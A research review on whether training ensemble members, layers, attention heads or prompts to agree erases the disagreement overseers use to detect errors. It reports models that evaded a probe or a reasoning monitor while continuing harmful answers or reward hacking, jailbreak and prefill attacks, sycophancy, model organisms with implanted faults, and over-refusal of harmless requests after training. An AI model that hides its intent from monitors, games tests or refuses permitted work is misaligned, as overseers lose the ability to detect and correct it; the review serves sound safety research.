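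Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the added diversity's effect on correct predictions. Large networks classify most images correctly and with high confidence. When all members give the right class a probability near 1, they can differ only if at least one becomes less confident in it. Training can't confine this effect to mistakes, because there is no way to tell in advance which predictions on new images will be wrong. Small networks are harmed less because they are less often confident and correct. Large networks that predict numbers also avoid the problem, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

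These findings fit the decomposition of an ensemble's loss into average member loss minus diversity. Mutual learning lowers both terms. With ResNet-32, diversity fell by more than the members improved, and the ensemble got worse. The match is only approximate, because the decomposition holds for loss and not for error rates. Rewarding diversity raises both terms, and in large classifiers the average member loss tends to rise faster. Collusion raises both terms by the same amount, which leaves the ensemble's loss unchanged.

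The two sets of experiments on matching also conflict less than they seem to. ResNet-32 has about half a million weights, far fewer than any network that Abe and colleagues count as large, so it is the kind of network whose ensembles need diversity. The strength of the matching term may also matter.

Ensembles can also be made diverse without directly reducing their members' accuracy, for instance by combining different architectures. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,400 such ensembles from independently trained networks. When members were equally accurate, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of a single architecture. But using more accurate members helped far more, even though accurate networks make very similar predictions.

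Rame and Cord had more success by making the members' features different rather than their predictions. They wanted members "to predict the same thing, but for different reasons". A second network, the discriminator, is trained to detect whether two members' features come from the same image or from two images of the same class. If it can, the members share some detail unrelated to the class, such as the background, and training pushes them to drop it. With four ResNet-32 members, ensemble accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.5%, and fewer of the members' errors coincided than when members were trained without the discriminator.

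### Disagreement as an alarm

Almost all of these experiments judge an ensemble by the accuracy of its combined answer. That accuracy doesn't show whether the members disagree when the answer is wrong, which an overseer also needs to know. In the ResNet-110 ensembles of Chen and colleagues, the combined answer was wrong on about 20% of images with or without matching. Matching made each member about two percentage points more accurate on its own, but it also brought the members' predictions closer together. An overseer would therefore have had less disagreement to use in finding about the same number of errors.

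The loss of disagreement would matter more if it occurred on images the ensemble misclassified, because the overseer would then miss those errors. If it occurred mainly on correctly classified images, the overseer would simply get fewer false alarms. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between predictions but did not report whether it was larger on the errors. Zhang and colleagues, Anil and colleagues, and Jeffares and colleagues did not test this either.

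Rame and Cord divided the number of errors that only one of two members made by the number that both made. For two equally accurate members, a ratio of 2 would mean that half of each member's errors were not shared by the other. Members trained with the matching method of Chen and colleagues were individually more accurate but, by this measure, shared more of their errors. Rame and Cord also tested whether their ensembles could recognise images unlike the training data, using the ensemble's confidence rather than the disagreement between its members.

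The analysis by Abe and colleagues is more directly relevant to using disagreement as an alarm. They took the images on which diversity-trained ensembles disagreed most and checked how an ordinary ensemble classified them. The stronger the reward for diversity, the more of these images the ordinary ensemble got right. Forced disagreement would therefore send an overseer to many cases that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Abe and colleagues did not run the same check on ensembles trained to agree. A mild agreement objective might remove mostly uninformative disagreement and so make the alarm more precise, but the finding that such an objective rarely hurts accuracy is not evidence of this.

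### Ensembles of language and reward models

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement between models that predict the next word or character. Its measure, *spread*, is the reduction in loss from averaging the models' raw scores, and can be computed without correct answers. When the researchers rewarded diversity, the spread grew at every model size, but the models' individual losses also grew and cancelled most of the gain. Abe and colleagues had found much the same with large image classifiers.

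They also tested whether disagreement among ensemble members predicts error. Since nobody knows the true probability of each next word, they used a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in and measured how far the members' predictions were from those. They then tried to predict this distance from the members' disagreement and, separately, from one member's own uncertainty. At the largest sizes tested in four families of public models, disagreement explained between 27% and 54% of the variation in distance, and uncertainty explained between 10% and 27%. In a fifth family, made up of small models that predict single characters, uncertainty was the better predictor at every size.

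So at least in the larger models, disagreement contained information about errors that a single model's uncertainty did not. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not train any of the models to match each other, so the result suggests what information an agreement objective might remove, but not how much of it would be lost.

Members can lose diversity without any matching term if they share part of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a small model up to some point, made copies, and continued training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Compared with models trained separately from the start, the copies lost a share of spread close to

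0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445.

By this formula, copies that share the first tenth of their training lose 31% of the spread, and copies that share the first half lose 63%. Training only small added sets of weights, called LoRA adapters, made the spread a further two to four times smaller than training all the weights. Developers often build ensembles from a single base model to save money, and such ensembles start with little disagreement.

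Model size had a more encouraging effect. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights cut the spread by 17% to 37%, depending on the family, but cut the error that remained after averaging by 32% to 53%, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the members' total error. The estimate depends on how much of the loss cannot be removed, which is uncertain.

Shared errors are a practical problem in reward models, which score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. A developer trains the language model to earn high scores, so it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as *reward hacking*. Averaging several reward models helps if their mistakes differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out, the trained model's true reward approaches the best achievable, with a shortfall that shrinks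 in proportion to 1/√n for n members. If the members share a bias, adding more only brings the trained model closer to the answers the bias favors.

In the experiments, shared training consistently weakened ensembles. Afrin and Shihab note that reward ensembles work best when the members differ before they learn to score answers. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which members with separate LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their final layer.

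Disagreement among reward models can also fail to show where more labels are needed. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving used an ensemble to pick which examples people should label next. The method did no better than random selection, although it had worked well for Krogh and Vedelsby's small networks in 1994. One possible reason is that reward models fine-tuned from the same base model differ too little for their disagreement to show where they are likely to be wrong.

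## Experiments on layers, attention heads and probes inside one network

The layers of one network share more than the members of an ensemble do, because each layer processes the previous layer's output. A middle layer may still point to a different answer than the last layer does, and researchers have used such differences to look for errors without running a second model.

### Reading a provisional answer from a middle layer

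A transformer's last step converts the final layer's activations into a probability for every possible next word. Activations have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply that step to a middle layer, as if the network had stopped there. The technique is called the *logit lens*. With hˡ for the activations at layer l,

pˡ = softmax(Unembed(hˡ)).

Unembed, the network's own last step, gives every word a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable word is the layer's provisional answer.

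Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, used these answers to estimate how much to trust the final one. Their measure, *internal consistency*, is the share of earlier layers whose provisional answer matches the last layer's. If 23 of the 31 earlier layers in a 32-layer model match, the score is 0.74. They tested four models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families on true-or-false questions about short passages, coin flips and chains of logic. When the models reasoned step by step, wrong answers typically had lower internal consistency than correct ones. Xie and colleagues also sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question and weighted each one's vote by its internal consistency, which improved accuracy by 1.8% to 4.9%, depending on the model.

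The raw readings can be badly skewed. On one dataset, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues corrected for this by rebalancing each layer's answers between true and false. That was reasonable for test sets with equal numbers of true and false answers, but an overseer of a deployed model might not know the right balance.

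Layers also provide little independent evidence about an answer, because once it settles at one layer, it tends to persist through the later ones. Internal consistency therefore partly measures how early the answer settled. A mistake that forms early and never changes would score as high as a correct answer.

Sometimes, though, an earlier layer has information that isn't used in the final answer. Xie and colleagues trained probes to read the correct answer from each layer of Llama-2-7B. Near the end of the reasoning, the probes did better on middle layers than on later ones. This kind of disagreement is the most useful to an overseer, because the network already contains the better answer.

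### Detectors from 2026

A method called CoCoA compares the layers' activations instead of their provisional answers. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, designed it to steer a model away from false statements while it writes. Where several next words are plausible, CoCoA generates a candidate phrase from each. It averages the activations over the words of a phrase, separately at each layer in the middle third of the network, and computes

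D = (1/N) Σ [1 − cos(Hⱼ, Hⱼ₊₁)].

Hⱼ is the average at layer j, and N is the number of middle layers. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so D is large when the activations change a lot from layer to layer. A second version compares each middle layer with the last one. CoCoA then picks the phrase with the highest value of log p − αD, where p is the phrase's probability and α sets the strength of the penalty. A refinement makes the penalty larger for improbable phrases.

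Subbalakshmi and colleagues tested the refined method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite popular misconceptions. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The layer-to-layer version raised the score from 37.8% to 50.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 49.9% to 53.4% for Mistral-7B. Both results beat three earlier methods for making a model's output more factual. The score fell from 42.7% to 40.2% for Qwen-2.5-14B, which declined to answer 37% of the questions, up from 22.5%. The score for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model barely changed.

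Only part of the gain came from layer disagreement. With α set to zero, CoCoA ignores disagreement and chooses among whole phrases by probability. The Llama model then scored 42.2%, so about a third of its improvement did not come from layer disagreement. For truthfulness alone, the share was nearly three-quarters, since choosing among phrases raised the score from 66% to 76% and the disagreement penalty added only four more points. Subbalakshmi and colleagues also compared the scores of correct and false answers directly and found medium to large differences, but those scores also combine disagreement with probability.

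Another reason for caution about D is that two layers can have quite different activations and still favour the same answer, because adding relevant information also changes the activations. D measures how much the network's internal state changed, and only indirectly whether its conclusion changed.

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, report much stronger detection. They had a model answer thousands of questions, used GPT-4o to mark the answers against a key, and trained a small network to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. This detector reads a single middle layer and does not compare it with anything, although the paper's full title refers to "representational inconsistencies".

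They measured success by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One rival, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how widely their meanings vary. Another, HaloScope, looks for signs of error in activations without needing marked answers. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, with the better of two versions of HaloScope:

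| Detector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| HaloScope | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| DRIFT, question only | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| DRIFT, question and answer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

DRIFT performed best in 10 of the 12 combinations of three models and four datasets. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it is trained on marked answers and semantic entropy needs no training. But it also worked on datasets it had not been trained on, with AUROC mostly between 0.75 and 0.93 when its input included the answer.

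Detection was best around layer 20 of Qwen's 28 and then declined. Bhatnagar and colleagues think the last layers discard information about confidence because the model doesn't need it to predict the next word. If so, the middle layers contain information about possible errors that the output lacks. However, Bhatnagar and colleagues write that DRIFT cannot detect systematic errors that come from incorrect training data. A model that learned a falsehood thoroughly may show no uncertainty at any layer, and comparing its layers would presumably not help either.

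### Training middle layers to give the final answer

Developers can make a model faster by training its layers to agree. If a middle layer already gives the right next word, the model can skip the remaining layers. *LayerSkip* (2024) trains earlier layers to predict the next word through the model's ordinary last step. The early layers can then draft several words for the later layers to check, which saves time when the two agree.

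An *early-exit loss* can take two forms, and they differ in what they would do to an overseer's evidence. The first trains every layer on the word that actually comes next in the training text:

loss = C(y, pᴸ) + Σ wₗ C(y, pˡ).

Here y is the actual word, L is the last layer, C is the cross-entropy loss and the weights wₗ set how much each earlier layer counts. The second form keeps the loss on the last layer but replaces each earlier layer's C(y, pˡ) with KL(pᴸ ‖ pˡ), the mismatch measure from mutual learning. This trains the earlier layers to match the last layer's probabilities, so only the second form is strictly an agreement objective.

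Suppose a user asks a network for the capital of Australia, and a middle layer predicts Canberra while the last layer predicts Sydney. If the training text gives Canberra as the answer, the first form pushes both layers towards the correct answer. The second form pushes the middle layer towards Sydney, and if it switches, an overseer comparing the two layers would see no disagreement.

Even the first form could weaken the signal, because it rewards every layer for settling early, and internal consistency is informative only if some answers settle later than others. It could also lead middle layers to discard information about confidence, if Bhatnagar and colleagues are right about why the last layers do so. But an early-exit loss could instead make the remaining disagreement more informative. Provisional answers are hard to read partly because ordinary training never requires a middle layer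 to work with the network's last step. Adding that requirement might remove skewed readings like the constant "True" in Llama-2.

### Attention heads

Research on attention heads has more often pushed them apart. Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, wanted the heads in a translation model to pick up different information. They added a reward for disagreement to the training objective and tried three versions, which made the heads differ in the information they draw on, in the positions they attend to, or in what they output. The output version is

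D = −(1/H²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(Oᵢ, Oⱼ),

where H is the number of heads and Oᵢ is the output of head i.

Rewarding attention heads for producing different outputs helped most. On Chinese-to-English translation, this reward raised BLEU, a standard score for similarity to human translations, from 24.13 to 24.78 when applied to one part of the network and to 24.85 when applied to all three kinds of attention. On English-to-German, it raised BLEU from 27.64 to 28.51. Rewarding heads for attending to different positions helped less, raising the Chinese-to-English score to 24.42, and combining the three versions of the reward brought no further gain.

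The formula rewards geometric difference between heads, whether or not they carry different information. Eight identical heads score −1, and eight heads at right angles to each other score −1/8, because the sum includes each head's similarity to itself. Four heads that point one way and four that point exactly the opposite way get the best possible score, 0, although all eight vary along a single direction. The same weakness allows learner collusion in ensembles.

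In contrast, making attention heads differ reduced accuracy in an experiment by Serov, Kuleshov and Zaytsev (2026). *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing* describes their network, which classified hand gestures from motion-sensor recordings. It is built on differential equations and isn't a transformer, but it has attention heads that weight the moments of a recording by importance. When they penalised heads for attending to the same moments, the greatest similarity between any two heads fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and accuracy fell from 92.05% to 87.50%. In a simpler version of the network, accuracy fell from 86.36% to 80.68%. Serov and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the penalty, which they say pushed some heads to attend to uninformative noise. That is plausible for short recordings with few useful moments, but they don't report a separate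 test of it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Serov and colleagues forced heads to attend to different positions, which was also the least useful of the versions Li and colleagues tested. Heads that attend to the same words can still extract different information from them.

Neither study measured error detection, and it isn't obvious how an overseer would use differences between heads. Heads normally perform different functions, so a difference between two of them doesn't mean that either is wrong. To check one head against another, an overseer would have to train a probe on each and compare the probes' outputs, but even probes on different models can make correlated errors.

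### A signal that ordinary training erased

Training can remove an internal warning even without an agreement objective. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes on middle layers to detect where a model would predict the next word poorly. Much of what such a probe detects is already visible in the model's output as low confidence. Carmichael therefore measured how strongly the probe's score correlated with the model's loss after controlling for output confidence and the overall size of the activations. Across 14 models, this correction removed an average of 60% of the original correlation. The AUROC figures for DRIFT were not corrected this way, so part of its success may also come from uncertainty visible in the output.

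A stricter version also removes whatever a second small network can predict from the final layer. The remainder is information in the middle layer that this network could not recover from the final layer.

The most informative comparison uses Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text by nearly the same method, with copies saved during training. Carmichael followed two of the models through training.

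| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining correlation, first checkpoint | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Remaining correlation, end of training | 0.246 | 0.106 |
| Stricter version, first checkpoint | 0.079 | 0.065 |
| Stricter version, end of training | 0.120 | 0.003 |
| Final perplexity (lower is better) | 20.6 | 18.4 |

Both models had the signal early on and nearly lost it about a ninth of the way through training. Only the smaller model recovered it for good. Meanwhile, both kept getting better at predicting text, and the larger model ended up as the better predictor, so a developer who watched only the prediction loss would have seen nothing wrong. More complex probes did not restore the signal to a healthy level.

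Size alone doesn't explain the loss. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model and a second 1.4-billion-parameter one also lost the signal, while much larger ones kept it. All three models that lost it have 24 layers and 16 heads, and no other Pythia model in the comparison has either number, so Carmichael could not separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. The training recipe also matters. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but the remaining correlation is 0.093 in Llama and 0.313 in Mistral.

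A more benign possibility is that the larger model had learned to express all its uncertainty in its output. The measure counts only what the middle layer reveals beyond the output, so it would also fall to zero in that case, and an overseer could read the warning in the output instead. The measure can't show whether the later layers took up the earlier ones' information or training erased it. The target was also next-word prediction on encyclopedia text, which is quite different from whether an answer is true. Where the signal survived, it was still useful in practice. On question-answering tasks, a probe allowed to flag 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the errors that output confidence missed.

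### Training against a probe

A developer can also use a probe's output as a training target, so that the model scores better when the probe classifies its activations as harmless or honest. This is close to an agreement objective, since training makes the probe's output match the one the developer wants. The model might change its activations without changing its behaviour, and the overseer would then lose a detector and gain nothing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

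*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on two models that readily answer harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and a Mistral 7B that had no refusal training. For each word of an answer, the probe produces a score z, which is positive when it detects harm. The loss is max(0, 1 + z), so it reaches zero only when z is −1 or lower, on the harmless side of the probe's boundary by a clear margin. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary prompts.

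When the researchers left the probe unchanged during training, the probe's loss fell to zero, but a standard harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 1 stayed above 0.40. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary, but the model kept giving harmful answers. An overseer who relied on that probe would have concluded that the training had fully succeeded. Probes fitted afterwards could detect harmfulness again, so the activations still contained that information.

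Results were much better when the researchers kept updating the probe on labelled examples as the model changed, and harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, an honesty score under pressure to lie rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of probes. New probes fitted after training had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training.

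The harmlessness scores make some of the improvement look more impressive than it is. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies, particularly from Mistral, were incoherent, though answers in the honesty experiment stayed coherent. The AUROC figures were measured on held-out examples from the same labelled dataset as the probes' training examples. They show that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a probe would catch the harmful answers a trained model still gives.

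Wehner and Fritz (2025) found in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, an earlier and smaller study, that how a probe is used in training also matters. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each toxic comment, then trained it to prefer the least toxic reply over the most toxic one. The toxicity scores came from either probes or a separate classifier that reads only the text.

| Judge of toxicity | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of newly fitted probes |
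|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training with the classifier reduced toxicity most, but it also left toxicity hardest to detect from the activations, even though the classifier did not use them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on a probe's preferences favors keeping the features the probe reads. They ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy, so the ranking may not hold. If it does, leaving a probe out of training does not guarantee that the probe will still work afterward.

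Models can also learn to evade a monitor that reads their written reasoning. Wehner and Fritz cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized reasoning that revealed reward hacking. The model learned to hide its intent and continued the reward hacking. This is only an analogy for layers and probes, because the penalty targeted the content of text the model wrote and did not compare it to a second conclusion. In both cases, training acted on the evidence of a fault and left much of the fault in place.

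### What a direct test would have to measure

None of these studies trains layers or heads to agree and then measures how well their disagreement detects errors. A researcher could test this directly with small open models by training the same model from the same starting point with three different losses: the ordinary loss, an early-exit loss on the actual next word, and a loss that matches earlier layers to the last. Each would need several runs, because the Pythia results show that a signal can also disappear under ordinary training.

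The test should then use questions with known answers and measure each model's accuracy and the share of its errors that layer disagreement flags. A drop in total disagreement would not show whether disagreement had become a better or worse signal of error. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and its layers disagree on 60 of the wrong answers and 180 of the correct ones. After matching, its final answers are the same, but its layers disagree on only 20 wrong answers and 30 correct ones. The share of disagreements that fall on wrong answers has risen from 25% to 40%, while AUROC has fallen from 0.70 to 0.58.

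Which model is better for the overseer depends on how many answers people can review. With time for 50 reviews, an overseer would find about 12 errors by picking at random from the first model's flagged answers, or 20 by reviewing all 50 of the second's. With time for 240, the overseer would find 60 errors in the first model's answers, but about 36 in the second's by reviewing all 50 flagged answers and another 190 at random.

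Two further controls would help explain a loss. The researcher should check whether the missing warning now appears in the model's output confidence, following Carmichael. The researcher should also fit new probes to the trained model, as in the work on probes, because an overseer can replace a broken detector if the information survives. If detection worsens in the model whose layers learned to match the last layer, but not in the model trained on actual words, the likely cause is that the middle layers copied the final layer's mistakes.

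## Experiments on models trained to respond alike across prompts

An overseer who can't read a model's layers can still look for disagreement between its answers by asking the same question in different words. Consistency training across prompts deliberately reduces such disagreement, usually to counter sycophancy and *jailbreaks*, wordings that get a model to fulfil a harmful request it would refuse if asked directly.

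### Matching answers or matching activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, compares two methods of consistency training. One of them, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues and trains a model to give the same answer with or without a misleading cue in the prompt. In the paper's example, the developer records the model's answer to a *clean* prompt, "What is 2+2?", and trains the model to give that answer to a *wrapped* prompt, "A math expert usually answers 5. What is 2+2?"

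The training is ordinary fine-tuning with a cross-entropy loss. The current model generates the target answers, so nobody has to write them, and they don't go out of date when the developer changes the model's rules.

*Activation consistency training*, or ACT, matches what happens inside the model before it answers. It uses the residual stream, the list of numbers at each word position that every layer reads and adds to. If h(t, l) is that list at position t after layer l, the loss is

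average over t and l of ‖h(t, l) on the wrapped prompt − h₀(t, l) on the clean prompt‖².

The target h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The average covers only the words that end both prompts, here "What is 2+2?", because training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues matched every position. ACT uses only prompts, not answers.

A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. Irpan and colleagues copied clean activations into a small Gemma model while it read wrapped prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying activations at a single middle layer raised the rate to only 65%.

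### Gains against sycophancy and jailbreaks

The sycophancy test used a standard set of multiple-choice questions, each with a wrong suggestion from the user added. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer.

| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
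| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Accuracy on the unaltered questions rose or fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. The four Gemma models became much better at resisting suggestions, while Gemini, which already resisted most of them, improved little.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but fulfilled when wrapped. BCT was much more effective than ACT here, at a higher cost. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful:

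| | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 24.0% | 8.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

After BCT, the model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last set, so it had partly learned to refuse anything that looked suspicious. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would fix this.

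Both methods rely on the model behaving well on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues warn that the training could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe, so they filtered the jailbreak data. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test can't detect this, because the user's suggestion was always wrong and ignoring it never did harm. A model trained to disregard users' opinions might also disregard useful evidence, such as a user's correct objection to a wrong answer.

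The two methods also change the model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT brought the answers to clean and wrapped prompts closer together but moved the activations further apart. ACT brought the activations closer together but barely reduced the loss that BCT trains on. After BCT, two prompts can therefore produce the same answer through internal processes that are less alike than before.

### Attention heads and MLP layers

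Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended the idea to two other parts of the network. One version matches attention, the weights with which each head draws on earlier words. The other matches the MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process one word position at a time:

attention loss = average of JSD(A on clean, A on wrapped)

MLP loss = 1 − average of cos(m on clean, m on wrapped).

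A is one head's attention weights, m is the list of activations inside an MLP, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss compares each head with itself under two prompts, never with another head, so different heads can still serve different functions.

Both versions reduced sycophancy substantially more than BCT did. On a measure where the untrained model scores 1, attention matching averaged 0.019 across five models and MLP matching averaged 0.19.

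Matching internal states did not fix some other faults. In a *prefill attack*, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. Gautam, Shah and colleagues explain that these words come after the whole prompt, and a transformer's activations at one position never depend on later words. The prompt's activations are therefore the same with and without the attack, so there is no difference for training to remove. BCT, which trains on the reply itself, eliminated the attack's effect. It also nearly eliminated the signs of distress that Gemma shows after a user rejects its answers many times in a row, whereas all three internal methods made them slightly worse.

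Training against one fault sometimes changed another. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT on jailbreaks reduced the sycophancy score from 1 to 0.42, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. BCT on frustration raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Surprisingly, the model trained on jailbreaks was no better at resisting them (51% succeeded, against 49% before), whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced jailbreaks on the same test from 76.4% to 11.0% in a Gemma model of the same size.

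The three internal methods had much the same effect on the model. Training on any one of them also lowered the losses of the other two, and all three shifted the residual stream in similar directions, while BCT shifted it in a different direction. An overseer who compares attention patterns under two wordings of a prompt may therefore lose that signal even if the developer trained only the residual stream to match.

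### Political answers in pairs

Some faults are visible only when somebody compares two answers, because each answer might seem reasonable on its own. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the same request about two religions. The model wrote a long critique of Christianity, but it declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a shorter, more qualified critique.

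Phan and colleagues compiled 50 pairs of topics from opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and scored the answers in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair treat their subjects with similar rhetoric. Helpfulness consistency measures whether the answers are direct and substantial. A model could score well on sentiment consistency by hedging everything, the useless kind of consistency that Pres and colleagues worried about, and on helpfulness consistency by adopting whatever slant the prompt suggests.

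During training, another model judges sentiment by comparing each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample on the same topic and scoring it from 1 to 5. The reward is highest at 3, midway between the samples, and is multiplied by a reward for helpfulness, so a balanced non-answer receives little or nothing. On a separate set of prompts, the reward depends on helpfulness alone. With about 500 prompts of each kind, sentiment consistency in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final figures were higher than those of any frontier model in the comparison. On an outside test with different prompts, the share of pairs that the model handled even-handedly rose from 82% to 98%.

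This is a looser form of agreement training, because the reward never compares the two answers. Each answer has to meet an outside standard, so the model can't satisfy the objective just by giving matching answers. But the standard can be skewed. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the sample answers lean to one side, the trained model will treat that lean as balance. An overseer who judged pairs of answers by the same samples would then see no bias.

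### Starting from models with a known fault

Most of these experiments began with models that usually behaved well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, began with models that did not. They built 108 *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to show a known fault, from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

- Reward hacking: the model games a test, for example by hard-coding the results that a program should compute.
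- Emergent misalignment: after training on risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- Spurious correlation: the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the "ambiance".
- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors, after training only on problems where the user was right.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including ACT and BCT. In the other five, the model answers new prompts and trains on its own answers. One method keeps the answer the model gives the highest probability, one uses a separate model to rank answers, and one keeps an answer only if it stays the same when the format changes. Another has the model revise its answer, and the last has the model grade it.

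Africa and Mani mainly count how often a fault became less frequent, because the size of the change varied widely between runs. The table separates ACT and BCT, which match responses across prompts, from the other five methods. Changes are in percentage points.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Five other methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 (63%) | 72 of 135 (53%) | 20 of 20, average −55.2 | 19 of 20, average −48.5 |
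| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 (72%) | 77 of 120 (64%) | 19 of 20, average −17.2 | 19 of 20, average −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 (50%) | 66 of 133 (50%) | 6 of 20, average +9.5 | 14 of 20, average −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 (25%) | 34 of 134 (25%) | 2 of 20, average +18.8 | 7 of 20, average +10.0 |

ACT and BCT account for most of the success against reward hacking. The other five methods reduced it in 53% of runs, about what we would expect by chance. Sycophancy, however, fell in only a quarter of runs under the other methods too. The evidence that prompt matching increases sycophancy is strong for ACT but not for BCT, since 7 reductions in 20 runs could easily be chance. Many runs share a base model and differ only in their random seed, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

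The paper reports two figures inconsistently. Africa and Mani give a total of 602 runs, but their detailed tables contain 682 because the tables list 160 runs of ACT and BCT instead of 80. For the method that ranks answers with a separate model, the average change in reward hacking is −27.7 points in one place and −21.5 in another, apparently because the second figure includes two runs on 70-billion-parameter models. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of a result.

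More seriously, ACT and BCT may have damaged the models. In one table, models trained with ACT averaged 28% on a four-option knowledge test and those trained with BCT averaged 26%, where guessing would give 25%. Models trained with the other methods averaged about 52%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to game a test, so part of the large fall in reward hacking could come from lost ability. However, a second table gives much lower scores for the same runs of the other five methods, at most 42% for any base model, so at least one table must be wrong. Irpan and colleagues found almost no loss on the same knowledge test when they used ACT and BCT on their own models.

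### Controls

To test whether consistency itself caused the improvement, Africa and Mani also tried plain self-training. The model wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next word, and trained on it without selection or revision. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with the more elaborate methods. Much of those methods' benefit may therefore come simply from training a model on its own ordinary answers, which dilutes the faulty examples it learned from earlier.

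This can't be the whole explanation for prompt matching. BCT reduced reward hacking by 34.4 points more than plain self-training did on the same models, and ACT doesn't train on answers at all.

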